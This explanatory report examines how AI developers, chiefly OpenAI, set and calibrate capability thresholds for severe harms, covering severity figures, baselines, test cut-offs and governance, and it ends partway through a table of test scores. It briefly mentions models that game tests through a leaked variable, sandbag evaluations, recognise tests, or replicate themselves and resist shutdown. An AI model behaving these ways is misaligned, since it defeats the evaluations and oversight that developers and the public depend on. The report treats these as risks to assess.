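# How deployment thresholds for severe AI harm are set, validated and audited

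## What a deployment threshold is and where it sits in a release decision

A deployment threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer has committed to stronger safeguards before release. The developer sets it before knowing what its next model can do. For example, the threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The companies building the most capable models publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the steps it takes when a model has them.

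In most frameworks, reaching a threshold requires the developer to add safeguards but does not forbid release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes the usual form as an if-then commitment: if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a weapon of mass destruction, the developer adds tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Meta comes closer to a ban in its 2025 framework, under which it does not release a model at the "high" level and stops developing a "critical" model whose risk it cannot mitigate.

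### From a feared harm to a release

The chain from harm to release is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that company's policy. Its links, with OpenAI's own terms for them, are these:

| Link | What it is | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | The event the developer wants to prevent | "Severe harm", with a floor in deaths or dollars |
| Threat model | Who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where a model would help | One for each of three "Tracked Categories" |
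| Capability threshold | A description in words of what a model can do that triggers stronger safeguards | Two levels, High and Critical |
| Test | An exercise that stands in for the real capability | Automated "Scalable Evaluations"; "Deep Dives" with experts or laboratory work |
| Cut-off score | A result, fixed in advance, that may mean the model has reached the threshold | "Indicative threshold" |
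| Determination | The formal decision that a model has or has not reached the threshold | Rests on a Capabilities Report |
| Safeguards | Measures that keep the capability from causing the harm | Refusals, monitoring, vetted access, security; a Safeguards Report covers them |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place | An internal panel assesses it; management accepts it or does not |
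| Release | The model goes to users | Management's decision |

A hypothetical company is deciding whether to release its model, Heron. It fears an attack with a known pathogen that kills thousands. Its threat model is a small group with basic biology training who know which agent they want but keep failing at the laboratory work, and who would succeed with an expert on call. Heron reaches the capability threshold if it can give such people enough help to make a known biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so specialists write 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and decide beforehand that a score of 70 per cent will count as a warning. Heron scores 78. The company then runs a slower trial, in which some novices work on harmless stand-in tasks with Heron and others with ordinary search tools. The Heron group does better, but by a margin that chance could explain. The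 company can't rule the capability out, so it makes a precautionary determination, which means it treats the threshold as reached. It trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests, adds a monitor that blocks suspicious exchanges, secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and pays outsiders to try to defeat these safeguards. They find two holes, and the company closes both. The residual risk is that an attacker finds a third and goes unnoticed. An executive judges that risk small enough, and the company puts Heron on sale.

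The score of 78 did not decide anything by itself, and the same is true of scores in practice. OpenAI's reviewers can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a Deep Dive, and they also weigh how sound the tests are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written with regulators in mind, accepts that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish that the model has it. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding an amateur through it, so a model that fails the questions probably cannot guide an amateur, while a model that passes may or may not be able to. This uncertainty is the reason for the precautionary determination, which led several developers to apply heightened safeguards in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report.

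Companies test a model's capability and its safeguards separately. To measure capability, OpenAI tries to bring out everything a determined attacker could extract, a process called elicitation. It uses the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Even then it treats the result as a lower bound, because later techniques may draw out more. Safeguard tests measure things such as how much effort a hired attacker needs to get past the refusals, or how fast staff catch misuse. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model but now calls that approach flawed, probably because a model that declines a plain exam question may still answer it for someone with a good jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat refusals. Because capability and safeguards are judged separately, a company can truthfully say that a model has crossed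 a threshold and is still fit to sell.

OpenAI's capability thresholds determine when safeguards must be ready. A model reaches the High threshold if its capabilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if its capabilities create a qualitatively new route to such harm, and it then needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI had no Critical model when it wrote these rules in April 2025. It announced its first, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* in September 2026.

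The bar for residual risk can also move. If a rival releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that most frameworks compare a new model with the AI already available, so each step up in danger can pass as a small addition. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem because it measures a model's help against the tools of 2021. However, the clause about rivals allows a comparison with other available AI when OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient, subject to the conditions above.

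### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Developers and lawmakers can also set thresholds on the risk itself or on the amount of computation used in training. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains what each type is good for.

Training compute is the easiest to measure. A developer can count operations without testing for dangerous capabilities, and so far models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. This is why lawmakers like it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and the US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting duty at 10<sup>26</sup>.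 But compute is a poor proxy for danger. Better algorithms let a developer build a risky model with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses small dangerous models. It also leaves evaluators with many large, harmless models to check. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute as a first filter at best. OpenAI seems to agree: legal compute thresholds help define which models its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, but its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't use them.

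A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. It measures what people care about most directly, and other industries use it. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have decades of data and understand how aircraft fail. The Forum points out that frontier AI has little history and may fail in ways nobody has seen, and that the outcome depends on how people and institutions respond. Setting a risk threshold also requires deciding how much risk is tolerable for what benefit, and the Forum thinks developers should not decide that alone.

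Capability thresholds are the compromise, and companies use them more than any other type. They are more closely tied to the hazard than compute thresholds are, and a developer can test for them without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. However, they don't account for context. The same skill at laboratory troubleshooting matters more in a model that anyone can download than in one available only through monitored accounts. The wording often doesn't specify the user either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets, where it is unclear whether the assessment assumes a novice or an expert attacker.

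Setting a capability threshold still requires a judgement about risk. OpenAI decided that a certain amount of help to novices "significantly" increases the danger, but it attaches no probability to that word. Google DeepMind's biological threshold is partly a risk threshold, because it depends on whether a model's help results in additional expected harm at severe scale. xAI moved further from a risk threshold by defining its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks, with no separate description in words. Such thresholds are easy to check, but their usefulness depends on whether the benchmark tracks the danger.

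Some thresholds are hybrids, such as Meta's. Meta starts from outcomes it regards as intolerable, writes scenarios that would lead to them, and asks whether a model would uniquely enable one. The Forum considers this a promising way to link capability and risk. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed more general thresholds for the whole industry, under which developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new level of intelligence. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Like compute, perplexity is a single number that is not tied to a particular attacker or harm, and OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence scores do not show whether a model is controllable.

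### Where the frameworks came from and what they cover

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which combined a list of risk categories, a scorecard for current risk levels and a governance section. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

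METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, while those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA grade risk in other ways. Only eight of the twelve companies state conditions under which they would halt development.

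Three domains recur: biological weapons, cyberattack and AI research. Many companies group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones as CBRN. The fear about AI research is that a model could automate the work of building its successors, so that progress outpaces oversight. Some companies, including Microsoft, place this risk under the broader category of autonomy. Companies differ on what else they cover. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), and Magic includes models that copy themselves and sustain their own operations. Cohere's framework mostly covers other harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

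Companies agree on which domains to cover but not on where to set the thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes existing thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, and warns that one company's safeguards achieve less if its competitors don't adopt comparable ones. Law now supplies some common structure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In the parts that METR reproduces, neither text specifies where a company must set its thresholds.

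### The documents

The framework is the standing policy, and companies revise it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. A system card comes out with a particular model and describes that model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a periodic Risk Report on the risks of all its models taken together. A reader can find what a company promised in the framework in force at the time, and what it found in the system card or Risk Report.

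OpenAI now has two frameworks. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to meet legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. For models covered by the newer framework, OpenAI also writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which overlaps with the system card.

The Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report described above are working papers for the company's own reviewers. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information, so outsiders usually see an edited account of the evidence, which matters a lot for any audit.

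### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads those working papers. It approves the threat models, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. After assessing the safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence on them, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The chair decides when the members cannot agree.

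The group only advises, and OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go or no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms, which it may renew.

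Release happens in several stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, when the company keeps a model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, when it tests alignment and watches the model's behaviour closely; and external deployment, when it must guard against misuse at scale. A model can cause harm before any customer uses it, so a threshold applied only at external deployment would come too late for some of the harms in the threat models.

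Under OpenAI's published procedure, only the board can overrule the chief executive. It can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Employees can raise concerns about breaches, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but neither can stop a release. The board gets most of its information from reports by the people it would be overruling.

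## How severe a harm must be before a threshold is set for it

OpenAI writes capability thresholds only for dangers that could cause "severe harm". Its *Preparedness Framework* defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Lawmakers in California and New York set a far lower figure, and developers have no common figure.

### The figures in use

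California's Senate Bill 53, which the online AI law archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

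New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's version is binding until then.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the best overview for the other large developers. The Forum's members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all had frameworks, but the Forum found no standard number for severity. It describes the economic damage that frameworks address as tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies.

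| Where the figure appears | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
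| Frontier Model Forum, on frameworks in general | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |

The rows measure harm differently. A cyberattack that closed ports for a month could do enormous economic damage while destroying little property, so it might count for more under OpenAI's definition than under the statutes. New York's law also excludes falls in share value, under a clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. A gas release that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statutory count. OpenAI's summary of its legal duties mentions only fatalities, but it gives the figure as an example of what its definition includes, so OpenAI may well count injuries too.

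OpenAI therefore works with two severity figures, and the lower one is at least twenty times smaller in casualties. OpenAI explains that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practice. The lower figure does not come with lower capability thresholds. The second biological tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the older document's High threshold almost word for word, and the third tier repeats Critical. This could be reasonable, since a novice with a known pathogen might kill fifty people or several thousand. Still, it suggests that the severity figure mostly affects which dangers get a capability threshold, and has little effect on where that threshold lies.

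### What reasons there are for the numbers

OpenAI justifies its high threshold in one sentence of a footnote, saying that it ensures the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This reason would support a threshold of 500 deaths or 50,000 equally well, so it doesn't explain the specific figure. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold.

The legislative record shows that the harm threshold in SB 53 changed, but not why. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the figure at more than 100 people. By September 2025 it was 50, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). That analysis lists the many ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but the list leaves out the lower figure, which widened the bill. The enacted law's findings, where a legislature sets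 out its reasons, name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers but do not defend either figure.

New York made the same change. An earlier RAISE bill from the New York State Senate defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The current definition is identical to California's (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York probably took its figure of 50 people from California. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that 50 is the right number.

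The casualty and financial figures in each definition also suggest that the drafters chose round numbers that seemed about right. If the two figures in each definition describe equally bad events, California's imply a value of about $20 million per casualty, OpenAI's imply about $100 million on their lowest reading, and the UK register's imply about £10 million per death. These values would be closer together if the limits had been derived from a common view of what a life is worth.

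California has no regular process for correcting its severity figures. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but according to AGORA's copy of the law, that duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, S. 8828 requires the office that administers the act to report each year from 2028 on any updates it recommends to the act, which could include changes to the severity figures.

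### Four criteria for tracking a capability

OpenAI requires more than severity before it sets a threshold for a capability. It tracks a capability, which means testing for it at every covered release and preparing safeguards, if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and the harm would be immediate or irremediable. OpenAI drew these five criteria partly from Meta's framework. The last one mainly affects slow harms.

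A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm. In autonomous replication, a model copies itself, resists shutdown, acquires money and computers, and commits crimes that add up to severe harm. That pathway is easy to sketch, so the risk meets a literal reading of the definition. But in 2025 OpenAI demoted autonomous replication to a "Research Category", which the company studies without setting a formal threshold, because the threat model was not mature enough. So in practice OpenAI wants a pathway detailed enough to examine. The Frontier Model Forum holds that an unlikely risk can still be credible, but warns developers against becoming too speculative. Neither gives a rule for how much detail is enough.

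To treat a risk as measurable, OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for harm. It cannot build such tests for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the law controls both information and equipment. It therefore moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories as well. It prioritizes nuclear research over radiological research because it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe.

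OpenAI has no capability threshold for nuclear weapons, which could kill thousands, partly because it can't test how much a model would help someone build one. There is a decent defence of this, since a threshold that nobody can test would never trigger anything, and a would-be bomb-maker would still need fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons and checks that they do. But whether a danger can be measured depends on the tester, and it seems odd to let that decide which dangers count. SB 53 explicitly names nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework for complying with that law includes them in its CBRN category, but the top two tiers of that category describe only biological and chemical threats.

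The severity criterion requires only one plausible threat model within a capability area to reach the figure, so the result depends on how broadly the area is defined. OpenAI combines chemical and biological weapons in a single category while acknowledging that biological ones are potentially more severe. It isn't obvious that a novice's chemical attack would kill or gravely injure thousands, but chemical weapons don't have to meet the criterion alone because biological weapons meet it for the whole category. This grouping is cautious when OpenAI decides what to track, but it may not be when OpenAI tests models. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicators for the whole category, so a model that was unusually strong in chemistry and ordinary in biology might not trigger them.

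Finally, a risk is net new if nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if the scale, the attacker or the cost is new, so automated cyberattack qualifies even though ransomware gangs operated before language models. This broader definition makes sense, since a thousand simultaneous attacks would be a different problem from ten, but it is easy to satisfy because almost anything useful makes some crime cheaper. The criterion excludes very little unless it specifies how much cheaper is enough.

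The two state laws use a different test to screen out existing dangers. They exclude information that a model outputs if a substantially similar form is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A recipe in a public manual is therefore outside the definition, but help troubleshooting one person's failed experiment probably isn't, because no manual contains it. Because the source can't be a foundation model, a developer can't cite a rival's chatbot to show that the information was already public.

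### The 2021 baseline and the clause about rivals

"New" is defined relative to a baseline year, which is 2021 for OpenAI's High biological threshold. The threshold compares a novice who has the model with the same novice who has unlimited access to the search engines, textbooks and papers available that year, so later models are never part of the baseline.

A company that compares its model with what is already on the market can miss a large rise in risk over several years. Suppose each year's best model raises a novice group's chance of success by 20 per cent over the previous year's. The company would report a 20 per cent rise every year and might call it small each time. After five years the chance would be about two and a half times what it was, which a company with a fixed baseline would see. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

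Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Forum points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer that holds to an old standard can fall behind others that don't. Fixed baselines are also hard to reproduce in trials. A trial in 2026 needs a control group working with 2021 tools, but search engines now mix AI answers into their results, and many participants will have learned some of their biology from chatbots. The control group is then better informed than the baseline allows, so the model's help looks smaller than it is.

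OpenAI doesn't apply the date consistently. Its threshold for AI research uses 2024, but its cyber threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a year, so the baseline could shift as tools improve. Other companies' baselines also varied when the Forum compared them in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weights models (those anyone can download), and Meta's comparison included other frontier models.

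The clause about rivals applies at the next stage, when a model has crossed a threshold and OpenAI is deciding how much protection it needs. The reasoning is that a rival's unprotected release raises the danger in the world and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened before it relaxes any protections, and must share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the rival.

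That last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other if each promises to stay stricter than the other. Anthropic had a similar promise in the version the Forum examined. The condition is weaker when a third company promises nothing, because the others then only have to be stricter than that company. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise is also open to risk creep, since each relaxation can meet it when judged alone.

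OpenAI could also reach the same result without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI lists this as an ordinary part of the assessment, with no duty to announce it. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a decision, and an outsider would have trouble telling.

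These rules may change with the rewrite that Constantin reported, though OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September 2026.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

A developer can use a risk threshold to decide what level of capability is too high, if someone is willing to supply the inputs. A severity figure alone is not enough, because it has no probability attached. All the numbers that follow are invented.

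Suppose novice groups attempt 10 biological attacks a year. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are then 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 a year. Suppose also that society tolerates at most 100 added expected deaths a year from the model, for a total of 200. If the number of attempts and the deaths per success stay the same, the capability threshold is the point at which the model doubles novices' chance of success to 0.2 per cent.

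In general, the added deaths equal the number of attempts, times the rise in the chance of success, times the deaths per success. Setting that equal to the tolerance gives:

allowed rise in success = tolerance ÷ (attempts × deaths per success)

If there is 1 attempt a year instead of 10, expected deaths without the model are only 10, and the total is allowed to rise to 110. The threshold is then a success rate of 1.1 per cent, an elevenfold rise. The same model could be far over the threshold with 10 attempts a year and well under it with 1.

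| Attempts a year | Success without the model | Deaths per success | Success at the line | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 2-fold |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.1% | 11-fold |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.11% | 1.1-fold |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.1% | 11-fold |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.11% | 11-fold |

In the first scenario, a tolerance of 100 deaths means one additional successful attack per century, on average. The number sounds precise and rather callous, but it makes clear what people would be disagreeing about if some accepted that risk for a technology with large benefits and others didn't.

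The model might also lead more people to attempt an attack. If attempts double from 10 to 20 and the chance of success stays the same, the extra attempts alone use up the whole tolerance. A capability threshold based only on the improvement in each attacker's chance of success would not account for this.

The same calculation can include safeguards. If they reliably keep nine in ten attackers from getting any help, only one attempt a year benefits, and the limit for the unprotected model's capability moves from a doubling to an elevenfold rise. A company could therefore justify releasing a model that has crossed its capability threshold, because the residual risk is still within the tolerance.

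Even if everyone agreed on every input, nobody could directly test whether a model crosses the threshold. A trial would need roughly 23,000 groups with the model and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent at the usual significance level. Developers therefore have to test parts of the task and infer from the results how much the model helps with the whole.

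### Are the inputs too uncertain?

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues for risk thresholds in one domain and objects that capability thresholds often leave the attacker unspecified. The sum above can't be calculated without specifying who the attackers are and how many there are. A company that writes "meaningful assistance to novices" can avoid the question, although its wording still implies an answer. The sum can also be used to work out how many expected deaths a company's threshold accepts, whether or not the company states a number. A company that sets its threshold at a doubling of success accepts 100 added deaths a year if there are 10 attempts, and 1,000 if there are 100.

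The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers lack the records of component failure that nuclear engineers have, so they mostly rely on qualitative judgements. The numbers they do have often come from consulting experts. Human attackers also choose their methods and adapt, unlike valves and pumps.

If the number of attempts and the deaths per success in the invented figures could each be ten times higher or lower than assumed, the threshold could fall anywhere between a 1 per cent rise in success and a hundredfold rise. That range is too wide to determine whether a model should be released. A company that wanted to release its model could choose inputs that put it below the threshold and present the result as science.

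The reply is a strong argument against using the calculation to trigger safeguards, but a much weaker one against doing the calculation at all, since leaving the numbers out doesn't make anyone less uncertain about them. OpenAI states that it already estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the tiers it publishes contain no probabilities. If the estimates are good enough to inform a release, the company could publish them as ranges, with the sources of its guesses. The capability threshold would still trigger safeguards, and outsiders could see which input most affects the choice of threshold.

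What probability of harm to tolerate is a separate problem, because better data would not settle it. If developers should not decide this alone, as the Forum holds, the public needs a proposed number to debate. So far, OpenAI and the two legislatures have specified only the size of the harm, and they use words like "meaningful" and "material" instead of giving a probability.

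## How a written threshold becomes a test score, and what is published about it

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only if it goes beyond the 2021 baseline. No exam measures this directly, so OpenAI has to choose a task it can test, set a score, and then judge how well that score indicates what the model could help a novice do.

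### From the wording to a cut-off score

Every covered OpenAI model first goes through automated tests, each with its own cut-off score. If the Safety Advisory Group then asks for a deep dive, experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, or an outside group may run a laboratory study. The determination rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an outsider who knows both the score and the cut-off can't work out what the decision will be.

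OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision, meaning that a model the test flags usually has the capability, and high recall, meaning that a model with the capability usually gets flagged. Lowering a cut-off generally raises recall but lowers precision, because the test flags more dangerous models and also more harmless ones. To measure either quantity, OpenAI would need models whose real capability it already knew, and it has none for biological weapons, where deep dives are an imperfect substitute.

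Developers choose the task based on a guess about what holds novices back. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the guess is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore asks its models about experiments that went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, classes this as a bottleneck assessment. The reasoning is that if a model can't remove a necessary obstacle, the attack fails whatever else the model can do. But specialists can pick the wrong obstacle, and a model that fails the test might then help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Developers also typically test each model alone, although an attacker could combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

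Developers can also compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe, which takes few resources and works well when the new model is clearly weaker. Another option is to have people attempt a harmless simulation of the attack with and without the model, which gives better evidence but takes far more resources.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three sources for a cut-off: the performance of human experts, data from realistic trials, and specialists' judgement with a safety margin added. Trial data would be the best basis, since it can show which test scores go with success at something like the real task. OpenAI uses expert performance for its High biological tests, probably because that is much easier to get than trial data.

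Expert performance is not a very good benchmark for the written threshold, which concerns a novice who gets help. A mediocre expert might give a novice plenty of help. On the virology questions in OpenAI's test suite, the average expert scored 22.1 per cent and the cut-off is 31 per cent, so a model that scored 28 per cent would beat the average expert and still fall below the cut-off. OpenAI could argue that a higher cut-off is justified because answering written questions is easier than coaching someone through an experiment. That may be right, but it needs evidence of how scores relate to real help.

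### What a full calibration record holds

Calibration is the evidence that links a test score to the real-world capability the threshold describes. A reader who wanted to check a cut-off would need at least the following:

- The cut-off itself, and the reason for choosing that number and not a higher or lower one.
- The human baselines, including how many people took the test, what they knew, how long they had and whether they could look things up.
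- The elicitation effort, meaning which prompts, tools and further training the testers tried, and for how long.
- The error margin on the model's score, and ideally on the human baseline too.
- Evidence that the score tracks the real task, for example a trial in which people did better at the bench when they used higher-scoring models.
- The date on which the developer fixed the cut-off, since a developer that has already seen the score can put the cut-off on whichever side suits it.

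Industry practice falls short of this. The Frontier Model Forum says assessment reports "may include" error margins and explanations of the cut-off, and it admits that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

### A score of 74 against a cut-off of 80

Suppose the company that released Heron tests its next model, Egret, on 100 independent laboratory tasks, with a cut-off of 80 set beforehand. Egret solves 74, and the company wants to conclude that Egret lacks the capability. (These figures are invented.)

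The 100 tasks are only a sample of the tasks the company could have set, and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score would vary:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For Egret the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 100), or about 4.4 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 65 to 83. The cut-off of 80 lies inside that range, so the test doesn't settle whether the model's long-run score is above or below it.

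The company could narrow the interval by adding tasks. If Egret kept solving 74 per cent, the company would need a little over 200 tasks before the whole interval fell below 80. It could also keep the 100 tasks and require a lower score. At this level of confidence, a model would have to score 71 or less to be clearly under the cut-off.

The interval covers only luck in the choice of tasks, not weak elicitation, where testers fail to get the best out of a model. If better prompts or tools add ten points, Egret scores 84 and crosses the line. A gap that large between a measured score and a model's real ability is quite possible. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the way the company counts refusals changes the score by 27 points. A company that wanted to allow for both chance and ten points of missed elicitation would need Egret to score 60 or less.

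The tasks also have to be independent. If the 100 tasks were four questions on each of 25 experiments, a model that understood an experiment might get all four right. The margin of error could then be up to twice as wide.

### Why a score can mislead

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. If the questions or answers were in the training data, the model may score well only because it remembers them. OpenAI tries to prevent this with private material. For its TroubleshootingBench test, it asked scientists to write down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, and to change several steps if a procedure came from a publication.

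Test software can give away information about the answers even when the questions are private. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find which of five candidate molecules bound to a target, without being told how many did. The number was always one, and some interim versions of the model worked this out from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test, along with one that graded DNA designs by another AI model's predictions rather than laboratory results, where it worried that a model could raise its score by copying the predictor's mistakes.

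Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a company wants to rule a capability out. Refusals are the simplest cause. OpenAI's policy is to test a version that hardly ever refuses, but the version of Astra tested for the High biological threshold refused often enough to distort the results. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as a correct answer. This gives a cautious upper limit for the refused questions but does not correct for poor prompts or missing tools on the other questions. To allow for better elicitation techniques developed later, the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

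Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. This is most obviously a problem for tests of what a model chooses to do, and OpenAI lists it as a limitation of its alignment tests on Astra. It could also affect a capability test if the model made less effort after recognising the test. A model might even underperform on purpose, and developers can't yet reliably detect this.

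### OpenAI's biological determinations

In July 2025, OpenAI gave a precautionary High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI activated the High safeguards even though it acknowledged in the launch's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model externally, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents.

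In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised both the cautious determination and the detail of the system card. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year. But taking precautions doesn't show that the tests behind them are good.

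OpenAI repeated the determination in almost the same words in *GPT-5*, the system card for its next major model. In September 2026 it applied the same caution to Astra, this time giving cut-offs and scores for four tests, all of which use questions about laboratory work.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off and its basis | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly with images | 322 | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
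| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
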